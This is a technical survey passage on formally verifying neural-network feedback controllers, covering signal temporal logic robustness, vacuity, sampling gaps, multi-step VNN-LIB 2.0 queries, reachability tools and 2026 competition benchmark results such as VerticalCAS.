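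A positive robustness value guarantees that the formula stays true under any smaller change to the trace. In the original trace, every gap can therefore change by any amount less than 1 metre. Fainekos and Pappas point out that one simulation can then prove the requirement for all runs from nearby starting states, provided those runs stay closer to the simulated run than its robustness value. Because the calculation applies only minimum and maximum to the predicates, a ReLU network can also compute it when the predicates are linear, and some verification methods use this.

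The calculated value can be smaller than the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that is constantly 0 and the formula "always, x is between −1 and 2, or x is between −2 and 1". The two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction and still satisfy the formula. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest end of each range, so the calculation gives 1. This error is on the safe side. It cannot occur when a satisfied formula combines its predicates using only "and" and "always", which are two of the operators that Saoud and colleagues showed to preserve convexity.

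### What the value leaves out

The value depends on units. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres and a speed of at most 30 metres per second. With a gap of 12 and a speed of 29, the margins are 2 and 1, and the smaller one, for speed, determines the value. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, its margin becomes 3.6 and the gap determines the value instead, although neither the car's behaviour nor the verdict has changed. To compare values across requirements, someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

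The value also reflects a single critical moment. In the worked example, the +1 comes from the gap of 11 at step 1, before the gap falls below 10. Raising the final gap from 13 to 100 would not change the value. It also does not show that the car recovers at the last permitted step. If the gap stayed at 8 for one more step before returning to 12, the value would drop to −1.

Donzé and Maler describe three signals that must be positive at some time in an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, another has only a short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three get the same robustness value because they have the same peak. They therefore defined time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes, and a way to combine it with the usual value.

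*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time during which a condition holds. In one of its examples, a signal must exceed 1 at four or more of the seven steps from 2 to 8. A signal that exceeds 1 at six of those steps meets the requirement, but one that exceeds it at only two does not. Both signals would satisfy "eventually" and violate "always", so neither of those operators alone would distinguish them.

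Several groups have looked for replacements for minimum and maximum. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) identifies a structural limitation of the usual definition and proposes an adjustable alternative. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several measures for planning. Smooth replacements appeal to researchers who tune a system step by step to raise its robustness value, because minimum and maximum can make the slope of that value change abruptly. However, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, caution that smooth versions are often unsound, meaning that a positive value no longer guarantees satisfaction. In their preliminary experiments, simple smoothing did not help and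 sometimes made the search worse. The minimum-and-maximum version remains the most common in testing and monitoring.

### Formulas that hold because nothing happened

If the gap is 20 metres at every step, the recovery formula has a value of +10, ten times its value for the trace in which the car recovered. The formula is true only because its trigger never occurs, which researchers call vacuous satisfaction. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) warn in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that vacuous satisfaction can hide real problems. For example, if a modelling error prevents requests from ever occurring, the model satisfies "every request gets an acknowledgement" even if the system would ignore a request.

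A common test for vacuity replaces the response with something impossible and checks the formula again. In the example, the new formula holds only if the gap is never below 10. The trace 14, 11, 9, 8, 12, 13 violates the new formula, so the recovery was necessary to satisfy the original one. The constant trace satisfies the new formula, so its success was vacuous.

Bacchiani applies the same test to learned controllers. In one example, an agent crossing a grid must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever visits a square labelled "act", later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward, one through both labelled squares and one through neither. Both satisfy the specification, but only the path through "act" gives evidence that the agent resets when it should.

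The test's result can depend on how the formula is written, which is a weakness. The recovery requirement is equivalent to "in every window of three steps, at least one gap is 10 or more", which has no trigger. Replacing the response in this version leaves a formula that no trace satisfies, so the test finds no vacuity, even for the constant trace. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) criticises an earlier definition of vacuity for a related sensitivity to the logic's syntax.

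Vacuous satisfaction can be compatible with good behaviour, since a car that never lets the gap shrink may be driving well. Bacchiani therefore also calculates whether any equally successful controller could have triggered the clause, to tell whether the controller's behaviour or the environment kept it from being triggered. Only runs in which the gap falls below 10, for instance because another driver cuts in, can show whether the car recovers.

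### What happens between samples

Computers usually record a continuous signal only at separate moments, so they can miss a violation that occurs between samples. Suppose the gap must never be below 5 metres. The car is closing in at 4 metres per second when it starts to brake, and the gap t seconds later is 6 − 4t + 2t². Samples at 0 and 2 seconds both show 6 metres, which gives a robustness value of +1. But at 1 second the gap is 4 metres, so the true value is −1.

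Leaving out samples can only raise the value of "always", because the minimum covers fewer moments, and can only lower the value of "eventually". Beaudin and colleagues note that coarser time steps therefore make safety requirements easier to satisfy and liveness requirements harder. In formulas that combine the two operators, leaving out samples can raise or lower the value.

An interval may even contain no samples. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a 2.4-second signal sampled every half second up to 2 seconds. The formula "always between 2.2 and 4.2 seconds, p" is true for any such signal, because the interval has no samples to check.

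Their remedy requires a bound on how much the signal can change between samples. The monitor first widens the formula's time intervals for "always" and narrows those for "eventually". If the samples are dense enough for the formula's intervals and their robustness value exceeds the bound, the continuous signal also satisfies the formula. In the braking example, the gap changes by at most 4 metres per second, so the bound for samples two seconds apart is 8 metres, and a robustness value of +1 is too small to guarantee this. With samples every 0.2 seconds, the bound would be 0.8 metres, and +1 would be enough. When the value is below the bound, the method is generally inconclusive, and the engineer needs more frequent samples.

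Three recent papers handle the problem differently. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) evaluates formulas on the same dense time grid it uses to simulate the motion. This makes a missed violation less likely, but the result still applies to a numerical trajectory. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) divides time into slices and records which of four patterns describes how each condition holds within a slice, rather than whether it holds at a single instant. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents a discrete-time logic and proves it equivalent to continuous-time STL under an assumption about the signals called the Signal Invariance Hypothesis.

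Beaudin and colleagues used one-second time steps to search for the parameters of three systems, including a small drone that must never rise above 1.4 metres and must stay above 0.9 metres after the first second. They then used CORA to compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system can reach from any permitted start, including states between time steps. By checking the formulas on these sets, they proved that the requirements hold in continuous time for all the parameters they had selected.

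## Can today's specification formats express time by copying the network?

VNN-LIB, the standard language for neural network queries, has no operators such as "always" or "eventually". Engineers can still express a requirement over a fixed number of steps in it by unrolling the closed loop. They copy the network once per time step and link the copies so that each copy's output determines the next copy's input. This produces one large query that doesn't refer to time and that an ordinary verifier can in principle answer.

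### Version 1.0: one network, evaluated once

A query in VNN-LIB 1.0 is a list of assertions about one network with one input and one output. The variables X0, X1 and so on stand for the elements of the input, and Y0, Y1 and so on for those of the output. The assertions describe a counterexample, so the property is false if some input satisfies them all and true if none does. For Property 3 of ACAS Xu, the assertions consist of the ranges of the five measurements and the four inequalities that define a violation.

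To cover several steps in this format, someone has to build a new model file that contains all the copies of the network and the plant's equations. The verifier treats the whole file as one network. Benchmark designers use similar workarounds for other gaps in the language. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose designers moved trigonometric functions into the network because VNN-LIB has none. In another benchmark, the acceptable output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that carries the input to the output.

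*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that merging copies of the network into one file prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between them, and that the merged file is not the one deployed. It also criticises version 1.0 for lacking a formal syntax, which led tools to implement incompatible variants of the language.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and the paper by Roy and colleagues sets out its theory. A query now starts by declaring one or more networks. Each declaration gives the network a name and lists its inputs and outputs, with their sizes and number types. The user pairs these names with model files when starting the verifier.

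A declaration marked "equal-to" refers to the same model file as an earlier one, as unrolling requires. "Isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. A query can also refer to hidden nodes, which are values computed inside a network. Since a network may now have several inputs and outputs, a controller with memory could pass its memory to the next copy if the model file exposes it.

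Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, which defines each query as the problem of deciding whether any inputs to the given networks make all the assertions true. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

The number types distinguish exact from rounded arithmetic. A query that uses a type such as "float32" concerns the network as it runs on a computer. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as an exact function, even though the result may not hold for the deployed network.

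Neither "float32" nor "real" fits a closed loop exactly, because the plant follows equations over real numbers while the controller rounds. A "float32" query would also round the plant's equations, and a "real" query ignores the controller's rounding errors, which can build up over many steps. The standard does not allow a query to mix the two types, because both sides of a comparison must have the same type and a query that uses "real" must use it throughout.

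### A three-step query

Roy and colleagues give no example with several time steps, but their grammar allows one. Take the earlier plant, whose next state is 1.2x + 0.4u, and suppose the state should stay between −1 and 1 for three steps from any start between −0.5 and 0.5. On a reading of the published grammar, the query would look like this, after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network step0
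  (declare-input x0 real [1])
  (declare-output u0 real [1]))
(declare-network step1
  (equal-to step0)
  (declare-input x1 real [1])
  (declare-output u1 real [1]))
(declare-network step2
  (equal-to step0)
  (declare-input x2 real [1])
  (declare-output u2 real [1]))

; the starting states
(assert (>= x0[0] -0.5))
(assert (<= x0[0] 0.5))

; the plant links each copy to the next
(assert (== x1[0] (+ (* 1.2 x0[0]) (* 0.4 u0[0]))))
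(assert (== x2[0] (+ (* 1.2 x1[0]) (* 0.4 u1[0]))))

; a violation at step 1, 2 or 3
(assert (or
  (< x1[0] -1.0) (> x1[0] 1.0)
  (< x2[0] -1.0) (> x2[0] 1.0)
  (< (+ (* 1.2 x2[0]) (* 0.4 u2[0])) -1.0)
  (> (+ (* 1.2 x2[0]) (* 0.4 u2[0])) 1.0)))
```

Both later copies refer to step0 because "equal-to" must not point to a declaration that also contains "equal-to". The two equalities are the plant's equations. The state after the third step needs no variable because no later copy takes it as input.

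For the controller f(x) = −x, no values satisfy the query, so the requirement holds for three steps. For f(x) = x, the earlier run from 0.5, with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 1.28, satisfies the query and so violates the requirement. A verifier returns values for all declared inputs, which here make up the trace. A one-step query would have found no violation for this controller, because no start in the range takes the state further than 0.8 from zero in one step. After three steps, the state is 4.096 times its starting value, so every start more than about 0.244 away from zero violates the requirement.

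The good controller is harder for a verifier, even though its states only shrink. The query gives a range for x0 alone, so the tool must work out ranges for x1 and x2 from the equalities. If it bounds each variable separately, it ignores the relation between x and u, as in the earlier calculation, and can only show that x2 lies within 1.28 of zero. The tool needs bounds that relate variables to each other, or it must split the problem into cases. PyRAT's developers say such relational bounds let the tool, which finished third in the 2026 competition, handle the new links between inputs and networks.

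Each copy also adds its own ReLUs, so k copies with n undecided ReLUs each can produce up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations. This quickly becomes unmanageable for ACAS Xu. At one step per second, the 159-second collision described earlier takes 159 steps. Each step needs five networks of 300 ReLUs because the choice of network depends on the previous advisory, even if the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation is fixed. The full query would therefore contain almost 240,000 ReLUs. Bak and Tran avoid such a query by searching on a grid.

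### What the grammar leaves out

Assertions in VNN-LIB 2.0 consist of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", so to use a temporal formula, an engineer or a translation program must write out its violation step by step. A violation of "always" is an "or" over the steps, as in the query above, and a violation of "eventually within k steps" is an "and" over the same steps.

Nested operators make the resulting query long. With one state per second, the earlier requirement that a car's speed settle within 30 seconds and stay settled for a minute needs 90 copies of the network. The speed could settle at any of 31 moments. The requirement is violated if, for each of these, the speed is too low or too high at one or more of the 61 moments in the minute that starts there. Written out directly, this takes 31 × 61 × 2 = 3,782 comparisons.

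That number is manageable, but how the comparisons are arranged can be a problem. The violation is an "and" of 31 long "or" clauses, whereas competition specifications are an "or" of "and" clauses. Converting the first form to the second by multiplying out gives up to 122³¹ clauses, which is more than 10⁶⁴. Better encodings exist, but they are not part of the format.

Differential equations also cannot be expressed, because the only arithmetic available is addition, subtraction and multiplication. An engineer must first replace them with equations for one time step. For a linear plant whose control input stays constant between steps, these equations can be exact at each step. The query still misses violations between steps, as in the earlier braking example. Roy and colleagues mention a proposal to add network derivatives, but these appear to describe how an output changes with the input,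 not how a plant changes with time.

Missing functions are less of a problem, because an engineer can put a plant's sines and cosines into a model file and declare it as a second network. The format allows this because it does not require a model to be trained. A given verifier may still not support the functions in that file.

The semantics also limit what a query can express. All of a query's variables fall under a single "there exists", so a verifier can search for a start and a disturbance that together cause a violation. This is enough for requirements that must hold for every start and every disturbance. But a query cannot express the requirement that, from every starting gap, the lead car has at least one way of driving that lets the gap recover. A violation would be a start from which every way of driving fails, and describing it takes a "for all" after the "there exists", which the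 format lacks.

If the lead car has only a few options, the engineer can list them. With two options per step, ten steps give 1,024 possible runs. Because the runs all start from the same state and share their early steps, 1,023 copies of the network are enough. If the lead car can choose any acceleration within a range, no finite list covers all its options.

Every query has a finite number of declarations, so unrolling covers only a finite number of steps. Proofs without a time limit use conditions on a single step that carry over to all later ones. VNN-LIB can express many of these conditions, but someone has to find them before writing the query.

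### A congestion controller in a chain

Researchers had copied networks to express time before version 2.0 existed. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) assembled benchmarks from networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes and job schedulers. One benchmark is based on Aurora, which controls internet congestion by monitoring the condition of a connection and adjusting the rate at which a computer sends data.

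When conditions turn from bad to good, the sender should raise its rate within a finite number of steps, though not necessarily at once. Since verifiers did not fully support temporal requirements, Lin and colleagues joined k copies of the controller into a "chain model". Each copy receives the previous copy's output and new measurements of the connection. The verifier then checks whether the last copy raises the rate if conditions are good throughout. This replaces a liveness property with a requirement that has a deadline.

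They trained controllers with about 600, 1,500 and 4,100 parameters and used the activation function tanh instead of ReLU. Besides the chain, they tested single networks and pairs of copies. The pairs served to check that better conditions never lead to a worse response, which compares two inputs and has nothing to do with time. The depth in the table is the longest path through the computation, and each time is an average over ten queries:

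| Version | Inputs | Depth | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30 | 6 | 2.19 to 2.97 seconds | at most 0.23 seconds |
| Pair of copies | 60 | 8 | 2.22 to 2.72 seconds | at most 0.23 seconds |
| Chain | 151 | 40 | 2.24 seconds (small), 3.97 (medium), 2.25 (large) | could not run |

Lin and colleagues do not state k, but the 151 inputs suggest five steps, since 151 is one more than five times 30. α,β-CROWN took little longer on the chains than on single networks, and the largest chain took less time than the medium one, so most of the two seconds is probably start-up time. The results show that short chains of small networks are feasible, but they do not show how the time grows with the number of steps, because all three chains have the same depth.

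Software support was a greater obstacle than computing time. Marabou, which handled the single networks fastest, lacked several operations and could not run any of the chains. α,β-CROWN failed on chains for two other applications, video streaming and job scheduling, because it did not support the "scatter" operation they used. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query can specify the links between copies, so the model file would no longer need operations that only join them.

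### What the chain checks

In their slides, Lin and colleagues draw a network link between each controller step and the next. The benchmark's chain has no such link, so its measurements can take any values in a range that counts as good, whatever rate the controller has chosen. In reality, sending faster can fill the queues along a connection and increase delays, so the controller's own decisions can end the good conditions.

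The requirement applies only while conditions remain good, so a proof for every sequence of good measurements also covers every real link where conditions remain good. The proof does not show whether the controller would cause congestion and then cut its rate again, perhaps repeatedly. A counterexample is less informative, because it may rely on a sequence of measurements that no real link could produce. Adding accurate equations for the link would remove such false alarms.

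The chain also tests only the last step, so a controller that raises its rate at the second step and then holds it steady fails the check even though it meets the original requirement. Passing the check still shows that an increase occurs within k steps. A more faithful query would search for a run in which no copy raises the rate. VNN-LIB 1.0 could have expressed this too, if the merged network had returned the outputs of all its copies.

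Even the faithful version would be a weak requirement. A controller that cuts its rate by 10 per cent four times and then raises it by 1 per cent satisfies it, although the final rate is about a third lower than the initial rate. A requirement on the rate itself, for example that the rate after five steps exceeds the initial rate, would exclude this behaviour.

Lin and colleagues consider many of their specifications "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". They also retrained the networks, so a violation in the benchmark would not prove that the original Aurora has the same fault.

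### Searching for longer and longer violations

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the chain was not new. Eliyahu and colleagues used it in 2021 to check learned controllers that manage congestion, video streaming and job scheduling, and Wu and colleagues used it in 2022 for job schedulers. Eliyahu and colleagues combined a neural network verifier with bounded model checking, an established method for verifying hardware and software. Bounded model checking searches for a violation within one step, then within two, and so on, until it finds one or runs out of time, so the first violation it finds is as short as possible. If it finds none within k steps, one may still occur at step k + 1.

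Bounded model checking can also refute some liveness properties, although no finite piece of a trace can do so by itself. It looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without the required event having occurred. If the plant and the controller are deterministic, the run will repeat that loop forever.

For example, suppose the state in the three-step query must eventually come within 0.1 of zero, and the controller is f(x) = −5.5x. The next state is then 1.2x − 2.2x = −x, so a run from 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 and never meets the requirement. An engineer can find such a run by requiring x2 to equal x0 and both x0 and x1 to be more than 0.1 from zero. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express all of these conditions.

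This search misses violations in which no state repeats exactly. Under f(x) = x, for instance, any starting state other than zero grows forever without returning to an earlier value. The method is better suited to systems that get stuck. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora's controller, under certain conditions, repeatedly lowered its sending rate and then stayed at the low rate.

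### Multi-step queries in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP adopted the new language quickly. In 2026, every benchmark in the main track came in both the old version and version 2.0, and four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The tools could handle most of the new queries and used the old version for those with unsupported constructs. Agate, a new verifier, did not yet support strict inequalities, which the three-step query above uses. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

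None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe runs a controller for several steps. The set drawn from NN4SysBench includes database networks and video streaming but not congestion control, so the chain model is absent. The network in an aircraft-maintenance benchmark takes sensor readings from several moments as one input and makes a single prediction. Two benchmarks include a plant to check one-step conditions for safety or stability. The 50 adaptive cruise control queries, which exist only in version 2.0, might cover several steps, but the competition report does not describe them.

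The competition's rules for counterexamples could also cause problems for unrolled queries. When the organisers rerun the network, they count a violation as fully correct only if it satisfies every constraint exactly. If the outputs miss their constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer is not used to overrule another tool's "verified". In an unrolled query, rounding can easily make one copy's output differ in the last digit from the next copy's input. The organisers could avoid this by taking only the starting state from the counterexample and simulating the rest of the run.

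For now, researchers who want to compare tools on multi-step control problems mostly use the separate competition for neural network controllers that Sasaki et al. report on.

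## How are safety and arrival within a time limit proved for a closed loop?

Reachability analysis works through a run one control period at a time, whereas an unrolled query covers the whole run at once and gets larger with every step. The tool keeps a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in, and computes the next period's set from it. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), this is the predominant approach to requirements of the form "reach this region and avoid that one".

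### One control period

A controller usually runs at fixed intervals, and the actuator holds each output until the next one. For each such period, the analysis has five steps:

1. Start with a set that contains all current states.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for those states.
3. Carry both sets through the plant's equations to the end of the period. If the plant moves in continuous time, also enclose the states in between.
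4. If the description of the new set has become too long, replace it with a simpler set that contains it.
5. Compare the result with the unsafe region and the goal, then use it as the start of the next period.

For five seconds of driving with a control period of 0.1 seconds, a tool repeats this step 50 times. Each step may make the set larger than necessary, as long as it still contains every state the system can reach. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves soundness by induction, showing that if the computed set contains all true states at one step, the next computed set contains all true states at the next step.

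If no computed set touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the horizon. If a computed set lies entirely inside the goal at some time within the limit, every run arrives in time. A computed set that touches the unsafe region doesn't prove the system unsafe, because the set may include states that no run reaches. To refute a requirement, tools look for a single run that violates it. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof.

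The usual check for arrival is stricter than the requirement, because it needs all runs to be in the goal at the same time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses such a check, although it defines arrival so that each run may reach the goal at its own time. Suppose x starts anywhere between 2 and 3 and falls by 0.4 per step, and the goal is the region from 0 to 0.5. Every run enters the goal, because the region is wider than a step. However, the set of states is always 1 wide, so it never fits inside the goal, and the check fails even when the set is computed exactly. Dividing the starting range into ten equal pieces and checking each one separately solves the problem, because each piece fits inside the goal at some step.

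### How the error grows

As the earlier plant showed, the error grows when a tool passes only ranges between the network and the plant. In that example, the next state is 1.2x + 0.4u and the good controller is u = −x. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, then u lies between −0.5 and −0.4. The tool computes a next state between 0.28 and 0.44, while the true one lies between 0.32 and 0.40.

The computed range is twice as wide as the true one, and the ratio doubles again at every step. Each step multiplies the true width by 0.8 and the computed width by 1.6.

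Splitting the initial set delays the problem, because small pieces take longer to become large. If the state must stay between −1 and 1 from any start between −0.5 and 0.5, the calculation gives:

| Equal pieces of the initial range | Steps for which the calculation proves the requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 11 |
| about 6,100 | 20 |

Using ten times as many pieces adds only about five steps. With four state variables, splitting each range into ten already gives 10,000 pieces. A method that keeps the relation u = −x needs no splitting here, and its computed range shrinks just as the true range does.

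Early tools for closed loops often combined a network verifier with a separate tool for the plant. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that these tools frequently had large over-approximation errors. Computing the network's outputs exactly did not solve the problem. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that exact methods split the set at every undecided ReLU, so the number of sets grows rapidly over time. The tools then had to merge the sets into one convex set or box, which lost much of the precision.

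### Zonotopes, Taylor models and linear bounds

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In the example, the states from −0.5 to 0.5 are written as 0.5α, where α is the factor, and the controller's outputs as −0.5α. Because both expressions contain the same α, the plant's equation gives 0.6α − 0.2α = 0.4α, which is exact. If the tool passed on only the range of u, it would have to write the output as 0.5β, with a new factor β. The next state would then be 0.6α + 0.2β, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.8.

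*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps such shared symbols through the whole loop and also uses them to decide how to split the initial set.

A ReLU bends at zero, so a zonotope can't represent it exactly. For inputs between −1 and 1, the usual method replaces the ReLU with the line 0.5x + 0.25 and adds an error of up to 0.25 in either direction, which needs a new factor. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which may also contain products and powers of the factors and can therefore have curved, non-convex shapes. For the same inputs, their formula gives the parabola (x + 1)²/4, which is never too low and at most 0.25 too high, so the band of possible errors is half as wide. However, the description gets longer with each layer, until the tool has to simplify it and loses some of the shared factors.

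A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For example, the equations of a pendulum contain sin x, which the polynomial x − x³/6 approximates to within 0.0003 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. For a plant in continuous time, the tool computes a polynomial that gives the state at every moment of a short time step in terms of the state at the start of the step. The starting state remains a variable, so the polynomial preserves the relationship between it and later states.

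Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the centre of a set, which causes problems when the set is wide. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it wider still. Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole interval, give an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The difference matters most for controllers that switch smoothly but sharply between modes. For plants with purely polynomial equations, the two methods give the same results.

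*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition for single evaluations, to closed loops. The user writes the network and one step of the plant as a single function. Over a box of states, the verifier computes linear bounds for this function, which are two linear functions of the input, one always below the output and one always above it. These bounds give the box for the next step. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the box into smaller parts, on which linear functions fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

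All these methods work forward from the starting states. Bak and Tran worked backward from the unsafe states on their grid, but this is harder without such a grid because a network is difficult to invert. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions and reports better performance.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual competition with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses interval methods and linear bounds. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant.

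Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so CORA's results cover 23 instances. It verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. CROWN-Reach has 14 verified, 7 falsified and 1 unknown, and JuliaReach has 11, 4 and 2. These three tools never contradict one another. The organisers don't rank the tools, and the following selection suggests that a ranking would mean little. Times are for "verified" verdicts, and a dash means that no result is listed:

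| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart with rotating arm, stay in a box | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
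| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

Much of the verification time goes into splitting the initial set into smaller parts. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 parts, while CORA verified the same benchmark about a hundred times faster. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach took twelve times as long as CROWN-Reach, even though it needed only 72 parts compared with CROWN-Reach's 225.

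In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA ran about 180 times faster on this robust controller than on the standard one, and CROWN-Reach ran about 6 times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 parts for the standard controller, compared with 25 for the robust one. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on its weights as well as its size, though one pair of networks can't show how large the effect usually is.

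CORA verified the cart-pole controller only after shrinking the initial range of each of the four state variables to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. The controller must balance a pole on a cart, and the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control periods in which errors can build up.

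JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor requirement for a smaller initial set, whose ranges in six dimensions are a hundredth as long, but lists the benchmark as unknown. The tools' totals are therefore not strictly comparable.

The docking benchmark remains unsolved. A spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it nears its target, and Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on this nonlinear requirement. The initial set probably contributes too. A spacecraft that starts at the set's closest corner and highest speed is already within 2 per cent of the limit, so even a small over-approximation produces an apparent violation. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much larger margin below the limit. In CORA's analysis, the computed set grew out of control although the simulated runs looked stable.

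The tool immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, it falsified the single-pendulum requirement that the other three tools verified. Its result for the attitude control benchmark is unclear, because the report's table lists it as falsified but the text describes it as verified.

Since 2025, the tools have mainly become faster. Their verdicts are essentially unchanged, but JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

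### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks of 100 ReLUs each, one for each possible previous advisory, and they resemble the networks that Teuber and colleagues studied. Once a second, the current network receives the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The highest-scoring advisory takes effect and determines which network is used next. Such switches are difficult for set-based methods, so CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the same advisory scores highest for every state in the set.

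The pilot has some freedom in following the advice. After "do not descend", for example, the upward acceleration can be 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of gravity. Because some tools cannot efficiently cover all these choices, the benchmark lets them assume that the pilot always takes the middle value, or always takes the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four rates. The altitude difference must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds:

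| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach give the same eight verdicts. JuliaReach ran only the middle acceleration, and its four verdicts match theirs. Each verdict takes less than half a second.

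The falsified verdicts in the last two rows give no information about the networks, because no advice could have met the requirement from those starts. The largest upward acceleration that any advisory allows is a third of gravity. Under the benchmark's equations, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upward at that rate is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. With an initial descent of 28.5 feet per second, the distance is 93.5 feet. At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on the pilot.

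A violation also doesn't mean that the aircraft collide. The check covers only the first ten of the 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. During those ten seconds, they can be less than 100 feet apart in altitude while still separated horizontally. A collision could occur in the 15 seconds that follow.

Even the "verified" result in the right-hand column covers only one choice of acceleration for each second, not every combination of choices. Choosing the "worst" acceleration at each step need not produce the worst run, because an acceleration that increases the distance now may lead to a different advisory later.

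### The benchmarks by temporal form

Most of the 12 benchmarks use one operator and one set of states, as their STL formulas show:

| Form | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always, from the start | Cruise control, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control, docking, VerticalCAS, cart with rotating arm (one controller) | G[0,5] (gap ≥ safe gap) |
| Always, after a settling time | Single pendulum, cart-pole | G[0.5,1] (angle between 0 and 1) |
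| Eventually | Unicycle, cart with rotating arm (two controllers) | F[0,10] (in goal) |
| Always, and at a fixed time | Navigation | G[0,6] (not in obstacle) and F[6,6] (in goal) |
| Reach and remain | Quadrotor | F G (altitude between 0.94 and 1.06) within 5 seconds |

These properties all have a time limit, so even those that require arrival are safety properties. Reachable sets suit them well because each computed set needs only one comparison with a fixed region. In the cruise control benchmark, the safe gap changes with the car's speed, but the comparison is still linear.

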